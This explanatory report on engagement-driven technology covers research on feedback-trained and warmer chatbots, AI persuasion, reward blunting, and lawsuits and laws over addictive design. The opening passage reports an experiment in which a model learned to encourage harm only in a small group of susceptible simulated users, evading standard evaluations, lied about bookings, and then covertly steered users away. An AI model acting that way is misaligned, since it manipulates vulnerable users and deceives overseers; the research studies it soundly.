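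Few real therapy patients would reward that, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The model learned to encourage only those users, whom it could recognise from their background descriptions, and gave the others appropriate advice. A system that looked for the single most popular reply for everyone would not have learned to do this, because 98% of users would have rated the encouragement down.

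This also makes the problem hard to detect. If 2% of users were susceptible and the model encouraged harm in nine out of ten conversations with them, the rate across all users would be only 1.8%. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxicity as it had before training.

The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful replies. Before training, they also had a second model remove conversations it judged harmful. On the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model being trained then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

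The experiment shows that the incentive exists and that a simple training method can lead a model to act on it. All the users were simulated, and the researchers say the experiment would be hard to run ethically with real ones. The descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or overdependent, although the effect persisted when the researchers left this out. The model was trained to optimize only one or two turns ahead, because longer versions were unstable, so the experiment did not test the long-term incentive that led simulated recommenders to change their users. The model mostly found weaknesses its users already had. The exception was a setting in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model made them more likely to do it. The researchers call that setting unrealistic.

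### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults that measured wanting and liking separately. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this direction in different amounts, they made five versions of the model, from very cold (−1) through unaltered (0) to very warm (+1). Warm versions joke, express feelings, claim to have had experiences and show a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one version to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

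The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on 100-point scales.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 |
| The model was likeable | +5.4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
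| Believed AI is conscious | +4.9 |

Warm models were more engaging than cold ones, but their lead shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. About half of this change happened because people came to like the cold models more. Liking for the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, or a little over 3 points in four weeks.

Wanting is harder to judge, because the main measure was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month with every version, and faster with the warm ones, while the sense of being understood declined. But sadness grew mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people may feel sad when something ends even if they don't especially want it to continue. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much time or effort they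 would have spent to get more.

The study's one measure of behaviour was whether participants spent optional extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% did. In a separate study of people who had talked to it only once, the odds were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28%. Overall, warm versions did not draw significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, because the coldest version also drew many. The evidence for the pattern that Berridge and Robinson found in rats therefore comes mainly from what participants reported, and their behaviour supports it only faintly.

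Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by the direction of their trends. For 23%, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign that dependency is forming. The sorting has no category for people who barely changed, so random ups and downs probably account for some of the 23%. Comparing the randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the warm model also discussed personal matters.

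Talking to a warm model for a month did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health compared with talking to a cold one. People felt somewhat better right after talking to a warm model, but this effect faded.

The trial comes close to detecting a preference shift on one question, the intention to seek AI companionship. The researchers asked about it before and after the month and compared randomised groups, as the fixed-choice method requires. A single conversation made no difference a month later, so the effect seems to need repetition. The 5.8-point gap is between warm and cold models, so part of it may come from cold models putting people off. The researchers measured the gap when the month ended, so it is unclear whether it lasts.

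Part of the shift may also come from new beliefs rather than new tastes, since people who talked to warm models were more likely to think AI is conscious.

The warmest version was less appealing than the moderately warm ones and produced less attachment. Warmth has a bliss point near 0.5 on the researchers' scale. They rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were getting warmer, with the median 2025 model at 0.28. Companies usually train on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth appeals most, so they may keep making models warmer, toward that point, even though people's enthusiasm fades.

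Attachment and overuse are also different problems, so a trial has to measure them separately. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person a day. The experiment used separate scales for emotional dependence on the chatbot, problematic use of it, and loneliness. A widower who depends on a nightly conversation but never talks longer than he meant to may simply have found company, while a student who loses whole evenings to a chatbot she feels nothing for has a self-control problem.

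### How much tailoring adds

Kirk's trial gives little support to the idea that content is powerful because it is fitted to the person. Participants easily noticed when the model remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without memory. Yet memory did not make the model more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on well-being. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI seem more conscious (4.5 points). Among people whose model had no memory, warm versions seemed 13 points more personalized than cold ones, so a friendly tone that is the same for everyone can create some of the feeling of being known.

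Research on persuasion supports the same conclusion, with one exception. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early statement of the theory, argues that an AI can write many candidate messages and select the most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews later experiments. In large experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization had only small effects on how persuasive AI was, and that the number of facts in its replies mattered most. Lin and colleagues, working in the United States, Canada and Poland, also found that AI moved voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The exception is a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages AI tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

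*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, practised live for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI was still reliably more persuasive. Coached experts could match it when it was limited to human typing speeds and message lengths. The AI's advantage seems to come from delivering more information faster, which it can do without knowing anything about the person.

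People learn something when the information is accurate, as with the clock-repair videos, but false or one-sided information may change their minds just as much. These experiments measured opinions, not values.

Tailoring may add so little here for either of two reasons, both consistent with the selection arithmetic. People may largely agree on what makes a case persuasive. If they shared 90% of the variation in their reactions, the most persuasive of 1,000 messages overall would be worth 3.1 to any one person and the message chosen for that person 3.2, so even unlimited personal data would make little difference. Or people's reactions may differ widely, but the system may know too little about the person to predict them, as in the top rows of the table. Entertainment probably depends more on personal taste than political argument does, but improving Netflix's already personalized recommendations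 still raised viewing only slightly.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If people mostly agree, tailoring will stay weak however much companies learn about their users. If the systems know too little, tailoring should grow stronger as assistants accumulate years of conversation, and the four weeks of memory in Kirk's trial would be too short to show much about this growth. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by giving many people the same large set of messages and measuring how much their reactions have in common. That would replace the assumed 30% with a measured figure. They could do the same for videos and chatbot replies.

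## Does heavy exposure dull ordinary pleasures?

Many people believe that heavy use of a product can make the rest of a person's life duller, and the product would gain from this, as in the example of the forty videos. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke popularised the idea in *Dopamine Nation* (2021), which argues that repeated intense pleasures leave people less able to enjoy modest ones, and that a period of abstinence restores the ability. People who practise "dopamine fasting" act on a similar idea when they give up phones, games or sweets for a while.

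Researchers call this effect reward blunting, meaning a reduced response to ordinary pleasures after heavy exposure to intense ones. A good test has to show that the exposure caused the loss, that the loss extends beyond the product, and that it continues after the person stops using the product but fades if they stay away from it.

Several temporary states can be mistaken for a lasting loss of pleasure. A woman who has just finished a tub of ice cream won't enjoy an apple, because she is full. The apple may also taste sour after the ice cream, though it would have tasted sweet an hour earlier. If she gives up ice cream, she may be bored in the evenings until she finds something else to do. In *Correlates of neural adaptation to food cues and taste*, adolescents liked and wanted a milkshake less after repeated sips, which is ordinary satiety. Their brains, however, responded more strongly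 to the cue that preceded the milkshake.

Berridge and Robinson's experiments on rats showed that pleasure can survive the loss of dopamine. A weaker dopamine response may therefore mean that people want something less rather than enjoy it less. Most studies in this field measure dopamine, brain activity or effort, and few ask people how much they enjoy things.

### Rats on a cafeteria diet

The best-known evidence comes from Johnson and Kenny (2010), in *Dopamine D2 receptors in addiction-like reward dysfunction and compulsive eating*. They implanted an electrode in each rat's lateral hypothalamus, a brain region that rats will work to have stimulated with a mild current. The weakest current that kept a rat working was its reward threshold. The threshold is normally stable over long periods, so a rise suggests that the reward system has become less responsive. The researchers then gave some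 of the rats rich, fatty human food for 40 days, while all the rats had unlimited ordinary chow.

| Daily access to rich food | Total calories | Share of calories from chow | Reward threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (9 rats) | Normal | All | Stable |
| 1 hour (11 rats) | About normal | About a third | Stable |
| 18 to 23 hours (11 rats) | Almost double | About 5% | Rose progressively |

The third group's thresholds stayed high for at least two weeks after the researchers took the rich food away. The experiment ended there, so it can't show whether longer abstinence would have brought them back to normal. In earlier work on rats that had been taking cocaine, a similar rise lasted only about 48 hours.

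With only chow to eat, the rats also took in far fewer calories than before and lost weight. Their pleasure in food could have been blunted, but they could also have been reacting to the contrast with the better food, or eating less because they were overweight and had plenty of reserves. In a later study, *Junk food diet-induced obesity increases D2 receptor autoinhibition*, rats taken off a cafeteria diet ate less chow and sugar only temporarily, but drank less alcohol for longer.

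Weight gain may explain the raised thresholds better than intense pleasure does. The rats with one hour of access got about two-thirds of their calories from a daily binge on rich food, and their thresholds did not change. In older experiments that Johnson and Kenny describe, researchers force-fed rats through stomach tubes until the rats had gained about 200 grams. Those rats also worked less for the stimulation until their weight returned to normal, even though the food had bypassed their mouths. Also, the rats whose thresholds rose most had electrodes in an area that responds to leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. If the rise is partly a signal that the body has enough fat, it is weak evidence about slot machines or social media feeds.

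Johnson and Kenny also examined D2 receptors, a type of dopamine receptor. Heavier rats had fewer of them in the striatum, a reward region that includes the nucleus accumbens. To test whether this mattered, the researchers used a virus to reduce the number of D2 receptors in other rats. Thresholds rose almost as soon as these rats got the rich food, but did not change in treated rats that ate only chow. Yet the treated rats on the rich diet ate no more and gained no more weight than untreated rats on the same diet. This counts against the popular idea that animals overeat to make up for lost pleasure, although this part of the experiment lasted only two weeks.

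The researchers did find something that resembles compulsion. They taught some rats that a light meant a shock to the feet. The light later put most rats off the rich food, but those with a long history of nearly unlimited access kept eating. These rats were no greedier than the others, since they ate less in the test sessions than the others did before the light came on.

### Which came first in people?

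Similar experiments on people use brain scans that track changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity. Stice, Spoor and colleagues scanned young women and adolescent girls while they drank a milkshake (*Relation between Obesity and Blunted Striatal Response to Food*, 2008). The groups were small, with 43 women and 33 girls according to HealthDay. Obese participants had a weaker response in the striatum than lean ones, as one would expect if overeating dulls the reward system.

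But a weak response could also come first. University of Texas at Austin's *Brain signals less satisfaction for obese people* (2008) reports that participants with a weak response were more likely to gain weight later, particularly if they carried a gene variant associated with weaker dopamine signalling. Overeating cannot have caused the variant, because people have their genes from birth. Stice's explanation is that people with a weak response get less satisfaction from food and eat more to compensate. A single scan of heavy and light people could not show whether the weak response was a cause or an effect of the difference in weight.

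Scanning people before and after they gain weight is more informative. Stice, Yokum and colleagues (2010) did this over six months in *Weight Gain Is Associated with Reduced Striatal Response to Palatable Food* and found that the striatum's response to tasty food fell in women who gained weight. They conclude that a weak response can both precede overeating and follow from it. But only eight women gained weight, and the researchers did not assign them to overeat, so something else in those months could have changed both their eating and their brains.

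Other results do not fit either account. *Youth at risk for obesity show greater activation* found that normal-weight adolescents at high risk of obesity responded more strongly to food than those at low risk. In *Relation of Overweight/Obesity to Reward Region Response to Food Reward*, overweight girls responded more strongly to a milkshake than girls of healthy weight. Identical twins of different weights are a useful check because genes can't explain any difference between them. In *Brain reward responses to food stimuli among female monozygotic twins*, the main comparison found no significant difference between the heavier and leaner twins' responses to chocolate milk.

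The evidence closest to the popular claim comes from a study of 151 adolescents of healthy weight. Burger and Stice (2012), in *Frequent ice cream consumption is associated with reduced striatal response*, found that those who often ate ice cream had a weaker striatal response to a milkshake made from it. The link did not depend on body fat, so weight gain can't explain it. One of the researchers told a newspaper that overeating fatty or sugary food seemed to change how the brain responds to food. The statistician Thomas Lumley disputed this in a 2012 blog post, *Ban icecream sniffing?*, pointing out that the response was no weaker in participants who often ate cookies, chocolate, hamburgers, cake or chips, and that it was unrelated to total fat and sugar intake.

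Burger and Stice report the same limit and compare the effect to the tolerance that drug users develop. Tolerance to one food is much narrower than a general dulling of pleasure. A teenager who has eaten too much ice cream may just be tired of it. Because the researchers scanned each person only once, it is also possible that a weak response to ice cream leads people to eat more of it.

### How far to trust the scans

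Several of the same researchers later found that repeated scans of the same people agreed poorly. *Test-retest reliability of functional MRI food receipt, anticipated receipt, and picture tasks* (Yokum, Bohon and colleagues, 2021) compared scans taken between three weeks and three years apart. Agreement was scored from 0, where one scan doesn't help predict how a person will rank on the next, to 1, where the scans agree perfectly. For tasting milkshakes and viewing food pictures, the average scores were between 0.07 and 0.20.

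Unreliable scans make real relationships look weaker. If one measure has reliability k and the other is perfect, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √k.

If the true correlation between brain response and later weight gain is 0.5, which would be strong, and k is 0.2, the observed correlation will average about 0.22. In a study of 43 people, a correlation must reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant. Most studies of that size would therefore miss the effect, and those that detected it would report a correlation well above the 0.22 average. Yokum and colleagues had already seen such findings fail to replicate. In one data set, the brain responses to a milkshake that predicted weight gain did so again in at most five of ten random samples from the same data. The link between responses to food pictures and weight gain appeared in only two of six data sets.

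Their own test may understate the reliability of the milkshake scans, because the scans were at least a year apart and the adolescents could really have changed in that time. But the picture scans also had low reliability over three weeks. Low reliability is a bigger problem for comparing individuals than for measuring a group's average change, so it weakens the predictions of weight gain more than it weakens the six-month comparison.

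Random assignment would settle which came first, and at least one trial has used it. *Do high sugar high fat foods rewire our brains*, an article by the American consumer group CSPI, describes how researchers gave 49 people without excess weight either a fatty, sugary yogurt or a leaner one with the same calories, twice a day for eight weeks. Those who ate the rich yogurt came to like low-fat pudding less, as the popular claim predicts, but their brains responded more strongly to a milkshake rather than less strongly. The result looks like the change in taste that follows a salty diet, described in the section on food.

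### Dopamine after a milkshake

According to the popular account, engineered food sets off a surge of dopamine much as a drug does, and repeated surges wear the system down. To test whether the surge occurs, Kevin Hall, who ran the ward study of ultra-processed food, and his colleagues gave 50 adults a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors (Darcey, Guo et al., 2024, *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*). Dopamine released by the brain occupies some of these receptors, so less of the tracer binds. The researchers scanned each person after an overnight fast and again 30 minutes after the person started drinking a 418-kilocalorie vanilla milkshake.

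The researchers had predicted a drop in binding, but the average was 2.9 both times. On the same test, stimulant drugs reduce binding by about 10–20% and nicotine by about 5%. Darcey and colleagues suggest that the milkshake's effect may be close to nicotine's and too small for the method to detect reliably. The scan's error for one person is about 6%, but averaging over 50 people would cut it to about 1%, so an average effect as large as nicotine's would probably have shown up. The response was unrelated to body fat.

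Responses varied widely between people. Those whose binding fell rated the milkshake more pleasant than those whose binding rose (73 against 48) and wanted more of it. But across the whole group, neither rating correlated significantly with the dopamine response, so the difference may be due to chance. The test could also have missed a brief burst of dopamine when people first tasted the milkshake, and the study excluded people with disordered eating, in whom a drug-like response might be most likely.

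A smaller study, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, found instead that binding fell significantly in 11 women after a similar milkshake. Darcey and colleagues think that positive results in small studies like this one may be false. The same study included six women with severe obesity, who had less receptor binding than the others before the meal. Their binding had not changed three months after weight-loss surgery. If overeating had caused the low binding and eating less could reverse it quickly, binding should have started to recover by then. But six women are too few to rely on, and Johnson and Kenny cite other work in which receptors increased after such surgery.

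### Giving up social media

Researchers cannot easily measure a feed's effect on people's dopamine thresholds, but they can ask people to stop using the feed. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 randomised trials in which a total of 10,106 participants gave up social media, cut down on it or carried on as usual. The outcomes included life satisfaction, loneliness, anxiety and depression.

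| Type of break | Improvement in well-being (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.31 |
| Full abstinence | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Limited use | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Therapy-based programme | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.79 |

An improvement of 0.23 means that someone who took a break would report higher well-being than someone who did not about 57% of the time. The figure for therapy includes the effects of the therapy itself, so it is a poor guide to the effect of abstaining. Results from individual trials ranged from −0.66 to 1.58, and in some trials people felt worse. One reason, according to *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*, is that people who leave also lose information, support and contact with groups that organise online.

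Participants also know whether they have given up social media, and many expect to feel better for it. On a ten-point scale where answers typically vary by two points, 0.23 standard deviations is less than half a point. People who expect to benefit could easily round their answers up by that much, and so may people who want to show that the effort was worthwhile. Researchers could estimate this bias by asking participants beforehand what they expect, or by having the control group give up something else, such as television.

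Even a real improvement would not show that the feeds had dulled ordinary pleasures, because people who stop scrolling also have more time to see friends, exercise or sleep, and they see fewer upsetting posts. If feeds do dull pleasure and it returns gradually, longer breaks should help more. Liu and colleagues found this for negative feelings such as loneliness, but not for overall well-being. Full abstinence should also work better than cutting down. It did in Liu's comparison, though the difference could be due to chance. But *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which people who used their smartphones for an hour less a day had larger and steadier improvements four months later than people who had given them up entirely.

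*Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* cites reviewers who found that people who abstained became more bored and craved what they had given up, though other aspects of their well-being improved. Boredom during a "dopamine fast" doesn't prove that the feed has dulled someone's pleasures, because it could equally come from having an empty evening. Cravings show that the person still wants the feed.

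Changing the feed instead of removing it seems to do little for well-being, since Gauthier and colleagues found no effect when they moved people between X's two feeds. This isn't evidence for or against blunting, because everyone in the experiment stayed on the platform.

### Drugs, food and media

The claim is best supported for drugs. Rats that could take cocaine or heroin for long sessions developed raised reward thresholds, while rats limited to short sessions did not. Weight gain is a less likely explanation here than it is for the cafeteria rats. In people, *Obesity*, a review, reports fewer available D2 receptors in those with drug addiction, and *Computational approaches to predicting treatment response to obesity using neuroimaging* cites work in which detoxified cocaine users released less dopamine. Some of these differences may have existed before the drug use, because the gene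 variant in Stice's study is also associated with a higher risk of addiction. In rats, thresholds stayed raised for about two days after cocaine, while the changes that Robinson and Berridge trace for months or years are changes in wanting. Someone who has quit a drug may therefore enjoy ordinary pleasures again well before they stop wanting the drug.

For food, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that people can tire of a food they eat often and that rich food can make plainer versions less appealing. No human study here shows that eating rich food makes a walk or a conversation less enjoyable. The rats' raised thresholds came with obesity, which leaves open whether very heavy people lose some general sensitivity to reward. Someone of normal weight who gives up ice cream for a month may enjoy ice cream more afterward, but has little reason to expect other pleasures to improve.

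For media, the claim is close to untested. Kirk's trial found that attachment to a chatbot grew while liking for it fell, but this concerned only the chatbot. The abstinence trials measured general well-being, which can rise without people enjoying particular things any more than before. A better trial would ask people, by phone at random moments before, during and after a month without feeds, what they were doing and how much they were enjoying it. If the feeds had only taken up their time, people would go for more walks during the month but enjoy each one about as much as before. If the feeds had dulled their pleasure, they would enjoy the same walk more as the weeks passed, and less again after they returned to the feeds.

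## Laws and lawsuits over addictive design

Juries, state governments and regulators have acted against engagement-driven products before researchers have settled whether the products dull pleasure or change tastes. They use "addictive design" to describe features that they say cause compulsive use, such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a person scrolls, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The term isn't a medical diagnosis, and it doesn't distinguish a self-control problem from a change in preferences.

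### Suing over the design

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A girl who becomes ill after months of watching dieting videos on an app generally can't sue the company over the videos, but she can try to sue over features the company built, such as an endless feed or 1 a.m. notifications, as recent plaintiffs have done. In the first of their cases to reach a jury, the companies' lawyers repeatedly objected that the questioning was straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

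Design is hard to separate from content because endless feeds and autoplay hold people's attention only if the content interests them. In 2023, two California judges drew the line differently. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the cases in state court, allowed a negligence claim to proceed because the features allegedly caused harm regardless of the content. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered each feature separately. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but held that Section 230 barred product-liability claims over endless feeds, engagement-based ranking and the lack of default time limits.

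The companies also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The court did not decide whether this applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave. X's published formula falls somewhere between the two, since the model predicts users' behaviour but the company chooses the weights and filters.

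The Section 230 and First Amendment defences conflict, because the first depends on a company's feed being other people's speech and the second on its being the company's own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old girl were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in the first trial was a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, whom the court papers call K.G.M. She sued in 2023, saying she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that compulsive use had contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial.

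According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, Kaley testified that she had spent all day on social media, that likes and notifications gave her an emotional "rush", and that she had no negative feelings about her body before she used the apps and their beauty filters. A therapist who treated her in 2019 said activity on the platforms could make or break her mood. Her lawyers asked Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, whether their companies had deliberately tried to increase the time people spent on the apps.

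The companies answered that her family history, troubles at home and school, and learning disabilities mattered more, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. They also said that she had used the apps to cope with or escape her problems. In the terms used for the forty videos, they were claiming that the apps met a want she already had. Even if that is true, the apps could still have made her worse, as drinking to escape sadness often makes people worse.

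California law did not require the jury to choose between these accounts. The companies' negligence had to be a substantial factor in her harm, meaning more than a trivial one, but it did not have to be the only cause. In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury decided that both companies were negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of risks the companies knew about. The jurors were not unanimous, but California does not require unanimity in civil cases.

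The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and, because it also found "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta's share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

Both companies asked Judge Kuhl to set aside the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on June 9, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and YouTube has said it will appeal too. The verdict does not bind other juries, and the appeal gives higher courts a chance to reject the theory that design is separate from content.

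### New Mexico and the school districts

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The New Mexico case was mainly about child safety, though news reports often pair it with the Los Angeles one. The state accused Meta of failing to protect children from predators, and the jury found that Meta had broken state laws against child exploitation. A company could lose such a case even if nobody found its feed hard to put down. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*, an article by a law scholar, puts the state's judgments against Meta at more than $900 million by late August. Meta is challenging them.

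School districts have also sued, over the cost of dealing with students' problems. Breathitt County in Kentucky was due to have the first trial, but the companies settled with it for $27 million. The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget* (2026) multiplies that sum by 1,300 districts to get $35 billion. This assumes that every district has as strong a claim as the one the lawyers put first, so the $35 billion is better read as a high-end estimate than as a forecast.

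A settlement ends a dispute without testing the evidence. The amount a company will pay to avoid a jury depends on publicity and the possible penalty as well as on whether the claim is true.

### The states' settlement with Meta

The largest case also ended in a settlement. A group of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and the trial began on August 18, 2026. California's lawyer told the jury that the company's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm. Meta settled eight days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing.

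Reports of the settlement differ on the number of states and the amount of money. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), 51 attorneys general took part. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) lists them as 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not take part. The 29 states in Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* are those with claims in the federal trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day it was announced, although some reports describe it as still awaiting approval.

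Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. About $12 billion is guaranteed, although Fortune (2026) found official figures ranging from $12.1 billion to $12.7 billion. The commonly reported total of $18 billion includes a separate $1 billion deal with Texas, according to *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (National Law Review).

Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap are required to follow equivalent rules for teenagers and make comparable payments, according to Tech Policy Press. If they are, the limits on Meta's own apps also become stricter.

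| Default for users under 18 | At first | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Instagram and Facebook | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Only a parent can lift these limits. According to Alabama's announcement, the two-hour limit lasts five years and the one-hour limit would last ten. The settlement also requires pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of use, silences notifications at night and during school hours, and bans visible like counts and cosmetic-surgery filters for minors. Teenagers will be able to choose a non-personalised feed and turn off autoplay. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

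Meta has agreed to pay more when its competitors face restrictions. It argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, and it has urged TikTok and YouTube to join. If Meta is right, shared limits protect its market position, and they would cost it about half a billion dollars a year over ten years. The argument resembles the case of the school where each student uses an app because the others do. A student who gives up an hour of Instagram loses less if her friends are not spending that hour on TikTok.

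The limits and the pauses work differently. In the opening section's example, two viewers each watch forty videos, but one wanted all forty and the other wanted only ten. A cap at twenty videos cuts the first viewer's gain from 160 to 80 and raises the second's from 10 to 30. A pause that makes viewers decide whether to continue barely reduces the first viewer's gain, and if it comes after the tenth video, it could raise the second's to 40. The pause helps the second viewer only if she stops to think instead of tapping it away, whereas a cap is cruder but works even on people who would dismiss any prompt.

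The feed without personalisation is only an option, and many people never change default settings. In the 2020 experiment, a chronological feed cut the time people spent on Meta's apps, so making such a feed the default would probably reduce use more than offering it as a choice.

### The European cases

The main law in the European Union is the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks to users' mental and physical well-being. The law expressly covers the design of recommender systems. The European Commission enforces it and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

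In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender, which it believed together put users into a kind of autopilot. It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, and suggested that the company switch off infinite scroll after a time and introduce effective breaks. In July it issued preliminary findings against Meta.

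A third set, on the videos that TikTok's recommender picks, followed on November 6. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and thinks it can harm minors and vulnerable adults.

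A preliminary finding is an accusation with reasons, and only a later decision can establish a breach. The company can inspect the Commission's file and reply, or offer changes that the Commission may accept in place of a fine.

The rabbit-hole complaint depends on a feedback loop that has two possible explanations. The system might learn that a sad teenager watches videos about loneliness to the end and show her more of them, which is the explanation Luo and colleagues favoured for the celebrity videos. Or the videos might make her sadder, so that she seeks out more of them. The Commission doesn't have to decide between the two, because either can be a risk that the company should have assessed, but the remedy depends on the explanation. If the feed only responds to sadness she already has, mixing in other videos would spare her some bad evenings. If the feed makes her sadder, the company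 would have to act early, before the system had learned much about her.

The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would address addictive design, and consulted the public on it in 2025. The law could apply to companies too small to fall under the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act.

### Statutes on feeds for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. They also restrict notifications at night. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general completes its rules, and her office published a draft of them in September 2025.

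Both laws roughly define an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts with information about the user or their device. Posts from accounts they follow can still appear in order of time. The definition therefore depends on personalisation and doesn't require anyone to measure how hard a feed is to stop using. A feed that showed a boy more chess because it had learned he likes chess would count as addictive, while an endless chronological feed with autoplay would not, even though it could keep a viewer scrolling on impulse just as easily. But the definition is easy to apply, because an inspector can check what data a ranking system uses without running an experiment.

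NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the California law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand for the time being. The judges reasoned that whether a personalised feed is expression depends on facts about each platform, so NetChoice could not defeat the feed rules for all platforms at once. But they blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default, because it singled out a particular kind of content and the state had less restrictive ways to protect children. Meta has since accepted a ban on visible like counts in its settlement with the states, a restriction that a legislature might not be able to impose on it.

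In June 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, which combines several child-safety bills. The act left out a proposed "duty of care" that would have required platforms to take reasonable care to avoid harming children. Civil-liberties groups had warned that the duty would lead to censorship or intrusive age checks.

### Companion chatbots

Section 230 is a weaker defence in lawsuits over chatbots, because the company's own model writes the words instead of another user, so free speech becomes the main defence. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with them. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, saying that she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google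 agreed to settle in January 2026.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to foster emotional dependence, and OpenAI denies causing his death. The lawsuit concerns GPT-4o, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made this model too flattering. Kirk's experiment linked warmer models to attachment, but it involved only adults and short conversations.

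Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. An earlier draft of the law would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which is how slot machines pay out, but legislators removed that provision.

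### What each forum has to establish

The table sets out, in simplified form, what the side bringing each kind of case has to show.

| Forum | What it has to show | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-injury trial (K.G.M.) | The company was careless or failed to warn, and this was a substantial factor in one person's harm | Whether the apps harm most users |
| State consumer-protection case | The company misled the public or treated users unfairly | Whether the apps made any particular child ill |
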